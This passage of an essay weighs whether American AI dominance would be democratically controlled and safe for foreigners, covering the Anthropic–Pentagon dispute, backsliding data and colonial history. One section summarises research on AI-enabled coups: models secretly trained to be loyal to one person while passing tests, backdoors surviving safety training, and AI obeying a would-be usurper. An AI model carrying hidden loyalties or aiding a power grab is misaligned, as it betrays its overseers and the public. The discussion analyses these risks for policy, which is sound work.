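| Alternation | A new government ends its predecessor's abuses | Both parties continue them |
| Openness to correction | Officials count foreign deaths and change their methods | Officials count only their own side's losses |

Drone strikes come closest to a test of how these institutions would handle robot armies, because they put no pilots in danger. The record so far is not encouraging. US presidents of both parties used drones to kill people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a father's attempt to stop the government from killing his son, a US citizen in Yemen. In 2016 President Obama ordered annual public reports on civilians killed in strikes outside areas of active fighting, a real step towards correcting mistakes, but President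 Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019.

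## Whether voters would control their country's AI advantage

Elections, courts and a free press can restrain an AI advantage only if the people who control it are accountable to them. If Americans elect a president but a company's chief executive or a general decides what the most powerful models do, an American lead in AI isn't really a democratic one. An Indonesian who hopes that American voters will object to the mistreatment of foreigners also needs those voters to have some control over the AI.

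### From the voter to the model

American voters elect a Congress and a president. The president directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which buy AI models from companies. The companies train the models partly on written rules about how the models should behave. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The voters' wishes can be lost at any of these steps, and so can the information that voters need.

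| Link | Orders it can give | How it can refuse | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Replace elected officials | Vote against them at the next election | What officials, companies, courts and journalists publish |
| Congress | Pass laws that bind agencies and companies | Withhold money | Testimony and, for some members, classified briefings |
| President | Direct agencies, and sometimes compel companies | Veto bills | Most of what the agencies know |
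| Military and intelligence agencies | Set the model's tasks | Officials can reject unlawful orders | Their own use of the model |
| AI company | Decide how to train the model | Turn down a contract or set terms | Its own tests, but not always its customers' use |
| Model trained on written rules | Direct other software | Decline a request | What its users and tools give it |

Courts can overrule most of these people, but only if somebody sues, and people cannot sue over a secret programme they don't know exists.

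Voters have the least control over the rules that AI companies write for their models. Anthropic's rules, published in January 2026, prohibit Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That could be a valuable safeguard, but no legislature approved it and the company can rewrite it. The prohibition would matter most in models built for military and intelligence use, but Anthropic says the rules cover its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit them.

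### Private companies under regulation

Private companies now own the leading American models. Their executives decide what to build and when to release it, and voters can influence those decisions mainly through laws. Polls suggest that most Americans want stricter AI laws than they have.

| Poll of US adults | What they said | What governments had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | 80% wanted safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed | Some states required disclosure, while federal testing was voluntary |
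| The same poll | 72% wanted independent experts to test AI | Six companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | 58% feared that regulation wouldn't go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far | President Trump ordered legal challenges to state AI laws |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever | No federal law set such a limit |

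The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits, so its question deserves some suspicion, but Pew has no such stake and found a similar tendency. But people can tell a pollster they want more safety without giving anything up, and few Americans have chosen a candidate because of AI. Politicians may be ignoring a preference that voters don't hold very strongly. This may be changing, since Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes lawmakers as under growing pressure from voters to slow AI down.

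Congress has sometimes resisted the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the vote only kept the states free to act. Amodei describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois then passed as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. His company supported all three.

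Disclosure lets voters see more, but it doesn't let anyone stop a dangerous release, and someone has to check that a company's disclosures are true. California's law doesn't require an independent audit. In October 2026 OpenAI told the state's governor that it would support annual audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The following month California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. State officials can evidently put some pressure on a frontier laboratory, but they have no authority over how the Pentagon uses the laboratory's models.

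The federal government has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a company dismissed its auditor, the accord would give voters no remedy.

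Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how companies report breaches and suggest better responses "under existing authorities", meaning without waiting for new laws. Its named leaders all come from the executive branch and report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high", which doesn't suggest the force will recommend slowing down.

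Amodei wants something closer to the regulation of aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would test large models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. This would give elected officials real power to refuse a model. It would also give a president a new way to punish companies he disliked, so the protections would be equally important.

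### A government project

Voters had almost no control over the Manhattan Project, even though an elected government ran it to build the first atomic bombs. The project is the usual model for having the government build a decisive technology if companies can't be trusted with it.

The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the Manhattan Project's secrecy in *Restricted Data* (2021). The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Officials hid the money in vague military budgets. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed more money. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April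 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. The public learned of the project years after Soviet spies did, when Truman announced that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

The people who knew what was happening had little power to refuse. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and rejected them. The petition went through official channels and never reached him.

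Voters might well have agreed with the decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings, but by then they had already happened. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, when the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. If a legislature took a year to respond to superintelligence, the important choices might already have been made.

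An AI project would be harder to hide from satellites, and from investors, who would notice if leading researchers vanished. But voters could know that a project exists and still not know whom its AI obeys.

History gives a rough idea of how likely such a project is. Researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled data on 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023. The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28%, according to an exploratory estimate based on his data. Control here means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. The numbers aren't whole because several parties shared some innovations. The government's share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects whose cost, as a share of the economy, would equal more than a billion dollars today.

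The sample is so small that reclassifying one invention would move the result by nearly four percentage points. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, the sequencing of the human genome counts as free of government control, although the government started and largely funded the main project. The 28% is a naive base rate that doesn't account for how AI differs from earlier inventions. Most obviously, private companies are already building the leading models, which makes a purely governmental project less likely unless the government takes over those companies.

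### Private models in government hands

The United States is closest to a mixed arrangement, in which companies build the models and the government uses them for war and intelligence. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which Jang presented as evidence about American restraint, tested who controls the AI in this arrangement.

The main facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.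 It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might compel it using the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. On 4 March Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who had just written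 the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael is now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

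The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

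On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products.

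Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious point, because nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could switch off an army in the middle of a battle would threaten democratic government.

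But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what the Pentagon asked it to do. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court's worry makes more sense for future models, because whoever trains the next version decides much of what it will refuse.

In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Congress could write both prohibitions into law. The elected branches would then set the rules, and nobody would have to rely on Amodei's conscience or the Pentagon's word. Without such a law, "all lawful uses" means whatever the executive branch thinks the law permits, at least until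 someone learns how the AI is being used and sues.

A company's refusal is a weak check because the government can use another company's models. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI limits much like those it punished Anthropic for defending. Amodei reportedly told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". The public can't tell who is right without knowing how the military uses the models.

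Even if Anthropic won completely, the outsider in Jakarta would gain little, because the prohibition on surveillance covers only Americans and the terms Anthropic defended would let the Pentagon use Claude to spy on her government.

### Control by a party and control by voters

Defenders of democratic leadership can reply that voters' control can be imperfect and still be real. Anthropic defied the president, kept selling its products, sued his administration and won one of its two cases, which a Chinese company could hardly do. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief supporting it, and that 149 former judges joined another.

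The Chinese Communist Party has several ways to direct companies. Its rules call for a branch in any firm with at least three Party members. State investors have taken 1% stakes, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Companies have no independent court in which to challenge such a demand.

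The Party also shapes the rules that companies train their models to follow. 2023 regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse. In the United States, companies write most of the rules for their models themselves.

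In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted his company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. Trump and Hegseth also punished a company, Anthropic, after its chief executive Dario Amodei spoke out, but he kept giving his opinion and a judge ordered the government to explain its actions.

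The Chinese Communist Party's control over AI companies has limits. Regulators softened their 2023 AI rules after companies and scholars objected to the draft, and a government that wants its AI industry to catch up with America's can't punish it too freely. Still, the Chinese government probably controls its AI companies more firmly than the American government controls its own. Someone who mainly fears that a company will escape all public authority should find China's system reassuring in that one respect.

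But the Party's control over companies gives Chinese citizens no control over the Party. The defenders are right that Americans have more say over AI than Chinese people do, but that is a very low standard. A country could meet it while a president and a few executives made nearly all the important decisions.

### What would count as democratic control

A better standard would ask whether voters' representatives could change what the most powerful AI does, and whether voters could find out if they hadn't. At a minimum, this seems to require the following:

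1. Legislators know what the most capable systems can do, including secret ones, before the government depends on them.
2. Laws, and not just contracts or promises, set the main limits on how anyone may use them.
3. No president, general or executive can secretly change whom the models obey.
4. People and companies can refuse to take part in abuses, or report them, without being ruined.
5. Voters learn enough to remove those responsible while removing them still makes a difference.

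The United States in 2026 meets these conditions only in part. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use its Mythos model, but no law guarantees that Congress will be told about the next such model. The courts are now considering whether the government may punish a company for refusing.

Secrecy also remains a problem. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel co-led by Elon Musk and the weapons manufacturer Palmer Luckey, to advise on future military technology. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge described the panel as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered its records preserved. The panel only gives advice, and three watchdog groups were able to take the Pentagon to court over it because they knew it existed.

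There is a good reason to demand more control over advanced AI than Americans have ever had over nuclear weapons, because AI might help a leader seize power at home. A leader might use it to read citizens' messages, replace disobedient officials or run the police, none of which is possible with nuclear weapons. This standard might still seem too strict, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent and most people still call the United States a democracy, but that precedent involves a weapon far less useful for controlling a president's own country.

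## Whether a dominant democracy would stay democratic

Whoever governs a country inherits its weapons, its intelligence agencies and its lead in AI. If the United States won a decisive advantage, a later president who stopped holding fair elections would have that advantage too. An Indonesian who prefers American dominance because Americans can remove their leaders is therefore relying on Americans still being able to do so decades from now.

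### How democracies fail

A democracy can end when soldiers overthrow the elected government in a coup, or when the government itself dismantles democracy. Elected leaders usually do this by gradually weakening elections, courts, press freedom and other checks, a process called backsliding. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution and the election rules, and his allies bought much of the press. By 2018 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, no longer rated Hungary "Free".

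Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, sorted past failures of democracy by cause. In the Polity dataset, which goes back to the early 19th century, coups caused 44% of failures, elected leaders caused 49%, and foreign invasions caused most of the rest. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972, coups caused 23% and elected leaders 76%. Coups have become much rarer, so the main danger to a democracy today is usually its own government.

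Backsliding is also harder to recognise than a coup, because a president who replaces election officials, then judges, then prosecutors may be able to defend each step as lawful.

### Wealth and age

Rich democracies rarely fail. Adam Przeworski and colleagues reported in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that, between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Using a longer record and leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that failed with an income per person above about $26,000, or after lasting more than 52 years. American income per person was about $55,000 in 2018. One explanation is that educated, well-connected people can watch their leaders closely and resist a power grab.

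Treisman estimated the yearly chance that a democracy with America's wealth and history would fail, using four definitions of failure. The table's last column is based on the assumption that this chance stays the same for fifty years.

| What counts as failure | Yearly chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No longer an electoral democracy (Lexical Index) | 0.00002% | 0.001% |
| No longer a democracy (Polity) | 0.04% | 2% |
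| No longer a democracy (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 3.4% |
| No longer "Free" (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 26% |

By the Polity estimate, German democracy in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail as American democracy in 2018. In the published version of the study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) still describes the American risk as extremely low. But he was estimating the risk of complete breakdown. A decline in the quality of American democracy remains quite plausible, according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary by Stanford's Europe Center of a seminar he gave.

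The record of rich democracies is also short, because few countries have been rich for long. Even if the true risk of failure were 0.3% a year for each country, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 country-years. The countries' risks aren't independent either, since a single depression or war can threaten many of them at once. For that reason, the Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* suggests a yearly American risk of 0.2% to 1%. This range is one blogger's judgement, but it is a reasonable warning against taking the smallest numbers in the table literally.

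Treisman's model also leaves out political polarisation, because he could find no reliable measure covering enough countries and years. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* names polarisation as one of four known threats to democracy, alongside inequality, conflict over who belongs to the political community, and growing executive power.

### The United States in 2025

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to measure democracy around the world. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that in 2025 the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. The university's *Democratic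 backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the US score fell by 24% in one year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The new score is about 0.57, according to the blog Blak and Black. It used to be 0.80 or higher, according to the Pew Research Center.

The largest fall was in V-Dem's measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president, which dropped by a third to its lowest level in over a hundred years. The measures of elections were stable, "for now". This combination is bad for foreigners, because Congress has sometimes helped them and they cannot vote.

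Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is less severe. It lowered the United States from 84 points out of 100 to 81 and still rates it "Free". The president and Congress got full marks for winning power in free and fair elections. But the country got only two points out of four on whether elected representatives determine policy, partly because the administration withheld money Congress had approved and spent other money without its approval. President Trump also issued more than 220 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term. Freedom House says that, among the 88 countries it rates "Free", only one other fell as far that year. Democracy Without Borders reports that the United States has lost 12 points over twenty years, while the average European Union member has lost 4.

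Both ratings describe 2025, so neither takes account of the November 2026 midterm elections.

Among other countries that matter in AI, V-Dem puts China in its lowest group, with North Korea and Eritrea. It lists Britain as newly "autocratizing", meaning that its democracy is declining substantially, not that it is an autocracy. It classes India and Indonesia as autocracies, although both hold national elections. By this measure, Indonesians who worry about losing their say to the United States have already lost much of it under their own government.

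### Whether the experts are too gloomy

These ratings depend partly on experts' opinions, which alarming headlines may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead at facts that need little judgement. They found that ruling parties around the world were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, that winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk, and that leaders weren't evading term limits more often. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists were being killed. Little and Meng think that growing pessimism among the experts probably explains at least part of the decline in the ratings.

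Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this on 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked half of them about global democracy and then about the country each knew best, and reversed the order for the other half. If gloom about the world affects judgements about particular countries, the first group should have been more negative about their countries. They were slightly more negative, averaging 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but chance could easily explain the difference. The global question did, however, make experts more negative about whether restaurants had improved in their country.

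This is some reassurance about the ratings, but not much. Only about 20% of the experts took part, several of the researchers work on V-Dem, and one survey question influences experts much less than years of bad news do.

Little and Meng's criticism has less force against the American rating for 2025. Their data end around 2021 and mostly concern global averages, which can stay flat while one country declines. Anyone can also check whether a president spent money without Congress's approval. Experts may disagree about how many points to deduct for that, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but it would be hard to argue that there was no decline.

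### How AI could make a coup easier

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and officers didn't carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. Democracy survived in this rich country partly because soldiers were reluctant to help end it.

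In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because plotters, like the dictators Amodei describes, would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. A president might order the military to use AI systems that obeyed him personally, or a general might control enough military AI systems to seize power.

The paper also warns about hidden loyalties. Someone who helped train an AI could make it secretly loyal to him while it behaved normally in every test. If armies and ministries then adopted it, he could have agents throughout the government without anyone knowing. AI that helped design its successors might pass the loyalty on. There is some evidence that this could work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that hidden behaviour they had deliberately trained into a model could survive standard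 safety training. Keeping a whole government's systems secretly loyal would be far harder than hiding such behaviour in one model.

A small group could also gain power by having the best AI to itself. A few people at a company or agency might use the newest models to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons while everyone who might stop them had only older ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several institutions access to the same capabilities, inspecting systems for hidden loyalties, and requiring AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. A model that reliably refused would make a coup much harder, because all the robots in an army running it would refuse to take part.

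If they are right, Treisman's base rates may be a poor guide to a country with very advanced AI. Wealth seems to protect democracy partly because educated people can resist, and their resistance matters less if the ruler doesn't need their cooperation. He may not need their taxes either. Treisman found that countries with large oil and gas revenues were more likely to lose their democratic status, though only in Freedom House's data and not in the other datasets. This is perhaps because rulers with oil money don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and a government that got its revenue from automated companies might not have to either.

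Dominance itself would add to the danger. Whoever seized power in Washington would also control the rest of the world, a much larger prize than any coup has offered before. And no foreign government would be strong enough to press for the return of elections.

### Small yearly risks over a long time

If a democracy has the same chance h of failing each year, its chance of failing at some point in n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.5% comes to about 22% over fifty years, and 1% comes to about 39%. Over a century, the same risks come to 39% and 63%.

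The annual risk of democratic failure needn't be constant. If AI raised it to 5% during five years of very rapid progress, the chance of failure over that period would be 23%, about the same as over 50 years at 0.5% a year. Nobody knows whether 5% is close to right. But someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years can't assume that the risk to democracy will stay at its historical level during those years.

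### Whether a coalition would be safer

A coalition of governments might reduce this risk. Forethought argues that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

Suppose that five democracies share power equally, and that each has an independent 22% chance of failing within fifty years. The chance that at least three fail is only about 8%, and the chance that all five fail is about 0.05%. These figures slightly overstate the danger, because a country that fails may recover before the next one fails. But the chance that at least one fails is about 71%, so the coalition would probably need a way to deal with an authoritarian member.

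The weak point is the assumption that democracies would backslide independently of one another. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as autocratizing at once, including the United States, Britain and seven members of the European Union. Allied democracies share recessions, social media and political movements, and members of an AI coalition would also share AI. If they all used one company's models, a hidden loyalty in those models could endanger every member at once.

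Suppose there is a 10% chance of a common shock that gives each of the five countries an 80% chance of failing. Without the shock, each country's risk is about 16%, so its overall risk is still 22%. The chance that a majority fails rises from 8% to about 12%, and the chance that all five fail rises from 0.05% to about 3.3%. The coalition still helps in this example, but it protects its members much less against the worst events.

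The members may not share power equally either. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States could decide most questions alone. For those questions, the chance of autocratic control is the chance that the United States becomes an autocracy, which is 22% in this example rather than 8%. The other founders could still block major decisions or use their kill switches.

Before using a kill switch, the British and Japanese governments would have to agree that their most powerful ally had stopped being a democracy. Because backsliding is gradual, they would have to make that judgment while the ally still held elections and denied the charge. V-Dem and Freedom House assessed the United States for the same year, and one removed it from its top category while the other kept it there. Governments that depended on American trade and protection would probably find the judgment harder than researchers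 do.

Forethought also proposes that the coalition's arrangements expire after a fixed number of years, so that members would have to renegotiate them. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of failure is about 5% over ten years, compared with 22% over fifty. But the member with the most power would have to let the arrangement expire, and a government that had turned authoritarian would have the strongest reason to refuse.

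### Autocracies can become democracies

Autocracies have also become democracies. Taiwan's government lifted martial law in 1987, after 38 years, and its people first elected a president directly in 1996. South Korea's military government gave in to mass protests in 1987 and allowed a direct presidential election that December. Freedom House now rates South Korea above the United States, as Dawn's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports.

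Using V-Dem's classification, Treisman counted 19 autocracies that became democracies between 2000 and 2020 and 15 democracies that became autocracies. The new democracies were mostly small, with about 370 million people in total, while nearly two billion people live in the new autocracies. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, though only 18 countries were moving towards democracy in 2025.

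Someone who says a Chinese victory would mean permanent autocracy is predicting that China won't change, or that AI will stop it from changing. That prediction may be right, but it is separate from the claim that China is an autocracy now.

The regime that matters most is the one in power at lock-in, when a regime or set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse. Suppose each year a democracy has a 0.5% chance of becoming an autocracy, and an autocracy has a 1% chance of becoming a democracy. The table shows the chance that the dominant country is a democracy at lock-in.

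| Years until lock-in | If it starts as a democracy | If it starts as an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 9% |
| 50 | 82% | 35% |
| 200 | 68% | 63% |

A country's current regime nearly determines whether it will be democratic at lock-in if lock-in is ten years away, but makes almost no difference if it is two centuries away. The strongest case for caring which country wins therefore comes from people who expect the decisive period soon, as Aschenbrenner does.

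AI might also make autocracy permanent. If Amodei is right, a ruler with obedient machines could never be overthrown, though a democracy could still become an autocracy. With the same 0.5% yearly risk, a dominant democracy would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 200 years. Amodei's argument is therefore also a reason not to create a power that a failing democracy could pass on to an autocrat.

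### What this does to the comparison

An outsider comparing American with Chinese dominance has to consider what each country might become. The invented figures used earlier put the chance of serious abuse of Indonesians at 5% under American dominance and 40% under Chinese dominance. Suppose the United States has a 22% chance of becoming an autocracy that would treat Indonesians as an autocratic China would, and China has a 39% chance of becoming a democracy that would treat them as a democratic United States would. The chance of abuse is then about 13% under American dominance and 26% under Chinese dominance. The gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to less than 14.

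This exaggerates the effect, because it treats a country that changes in its fiftieth year as if it had changed at the start. If AI prevents autocracies from democratising, the Chinese figure stays at 40% and the gap is much wider. Under either assumption, the risk from American dominance has more than doubled, but it is still lower than the risk from Chinese dominance, so an Indonesian who had to choose would still have reason to choose the United States.

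She would have more reason to resist having to choose. Once she allows for American backsliding, a balance of power that kept its own risk near 5% would be safer than American dominance, whereas the two were equally safe in the earlier example. If one of two rival powers became a harsher autocracy, the other could still resist it and weaker countries could turn to that rival for help, which they couldn't do if the only dominant power became one.

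## How dominant democracies have treated foreign peoples

Nobody can measure the chance that a dominant United States would abuse Indonesians, so the best evidence available is how several democracies have used great power over foreigners in the past. Most of them let far fewer people vote than democracies do today, so it also matters who could vote at the time.

### Athens

In 427 BC the city of Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, surrendered to Athens after a failed revolt. The Athenian assembly, in which any adult male citizen could vote, decided to kill all the city's men and enslave its women and children, and sent a ship with the order. Thucydides writes in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* that by the next day most citizens wanted a chance to reconsider. In his account, the politician Cleon urged them to stand firm and teach their other allies that "the penalty of rebellion is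 death". Cleon's opponent, Diodotus, set justice aside and argued that rebels who expected no mercy would never surrender, which would be bad for Athens.

Diodotus won narrowly. A second ship arrived as the Athenian commander was about to carry out the first order. The Athenians still executed the supposed ringleaders. Their number in the surviving text is slightly over a thousand, though some scholars suspect that a copyist misread a figure closer to 30.

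In this case, a democracy corrected a mistake within a day. But the Mytileneans had no vote, and they survived because the Athenians changed their minds. In 416 BC, when the neutral island of Melos refused to join their empire, the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children, without reconsidering.

Sparta, an oligarchy, behaved much the same way. It executed more than 200 defenders of Plataea in the same summer as the Mytilene debate, and in the winter before Melos it killed the free men it captured at Hysiae. By the standards of the time, Athenian democracy benefited foreigners only slightly, if at all.

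### Colonies of elected governments

Modern democracies ruled much larger populations. The table gives the range of common estimates of how many colonised people died. Many died of hunger and disease, so the estimates depend partly on assumptions about how many would have died anyway.

| Case | Who could vote in the ruling country | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Indian famine of 1876–78 | About a third of men | 5.5 to 10.3 million |
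| Britain, Bengal famine of 1943–44 | All adults | 1.5 to 3.8 million |
| United States, Philippine war of 1899–1902 | Most men, but few Black men in the South and few women | 200,000 to 1 million |
| France, Algerian war of 1954–62 | All adults | 250,000 to 1.5 million |

British officials knew how to prevent famine deaths before the disaster of the late 1870s. In 1874 Sir Richard Temple imported rice from Burma to Bihar, and almost nobody starved, but critics attacked him for wasting money. When famine struck southern India two years later, the government sent Temple to keep costs down, and he cut the ration for hard labour to about a pound of grain a day and a small cash wage. India went on exporting grain. A commission afterwards drew up rules on when officials should open relief works, but millions more died in the famines of the late 1890s.

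Every British adult could vote by 1943, yet the war cabinet turned down repeated requests for ships to carry grain to Bengal during that year's famine. Historians disagree about how much these refusals worsened the famine. A cyclone, wartime inflation, the loss of Burmese rice to Japan and the failures of Bengal's own elected ministry all contributed to it, and Britain was short of ships. Still, universal suffrage in Britain evidently didn't make the government treat a famine in Bengal as it would have treated one at home.

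The American war in the Philippines began after the United States bought the islands from Spain and refused to recognise the republic Filipinos had declared. The journalist Stephen Kinzer puts the Filipino dead at about 200,000, at the low end of estimates. American voters had a chance to object in 1900, when William Jennings Bryan campaigned for president against annexation, but he lost. The press and the Senate exposed some of the army's crimes. General Jacob Smith, who had told a subordinate to kill everyone over the age of ten on the island of Samar, faced a court martial but got only a reprimand and early retirement.

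The later record in the Philippines is much better. Congress promised independence in 1916 and set a timetable in 1934. Although some of the pressure came from American farmers who wanted to keep out Philippine sugar, the Philippines became independent on schedule in 1946.

France was a monarchy when it invaded Algeria in 1830, but its later republics kept the colony. A 1947 law gave Algeria an assembly with 60 seats for an electorate made up mainly of its million or so European settlers, and 60 for the other eight million people. French officials then rigged the first election, so although French democracy had extended the vote to people it ruled, the state made sure their votes couldn't change anything.

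### Counting covert operations and meddling

After 1945 the United States, the leading democracy, seldom took colonies but often tried to choose other countries' governments. For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched declassified American records for attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and 6 open ones. US-backed forces came to power in 25 of the covert cases.

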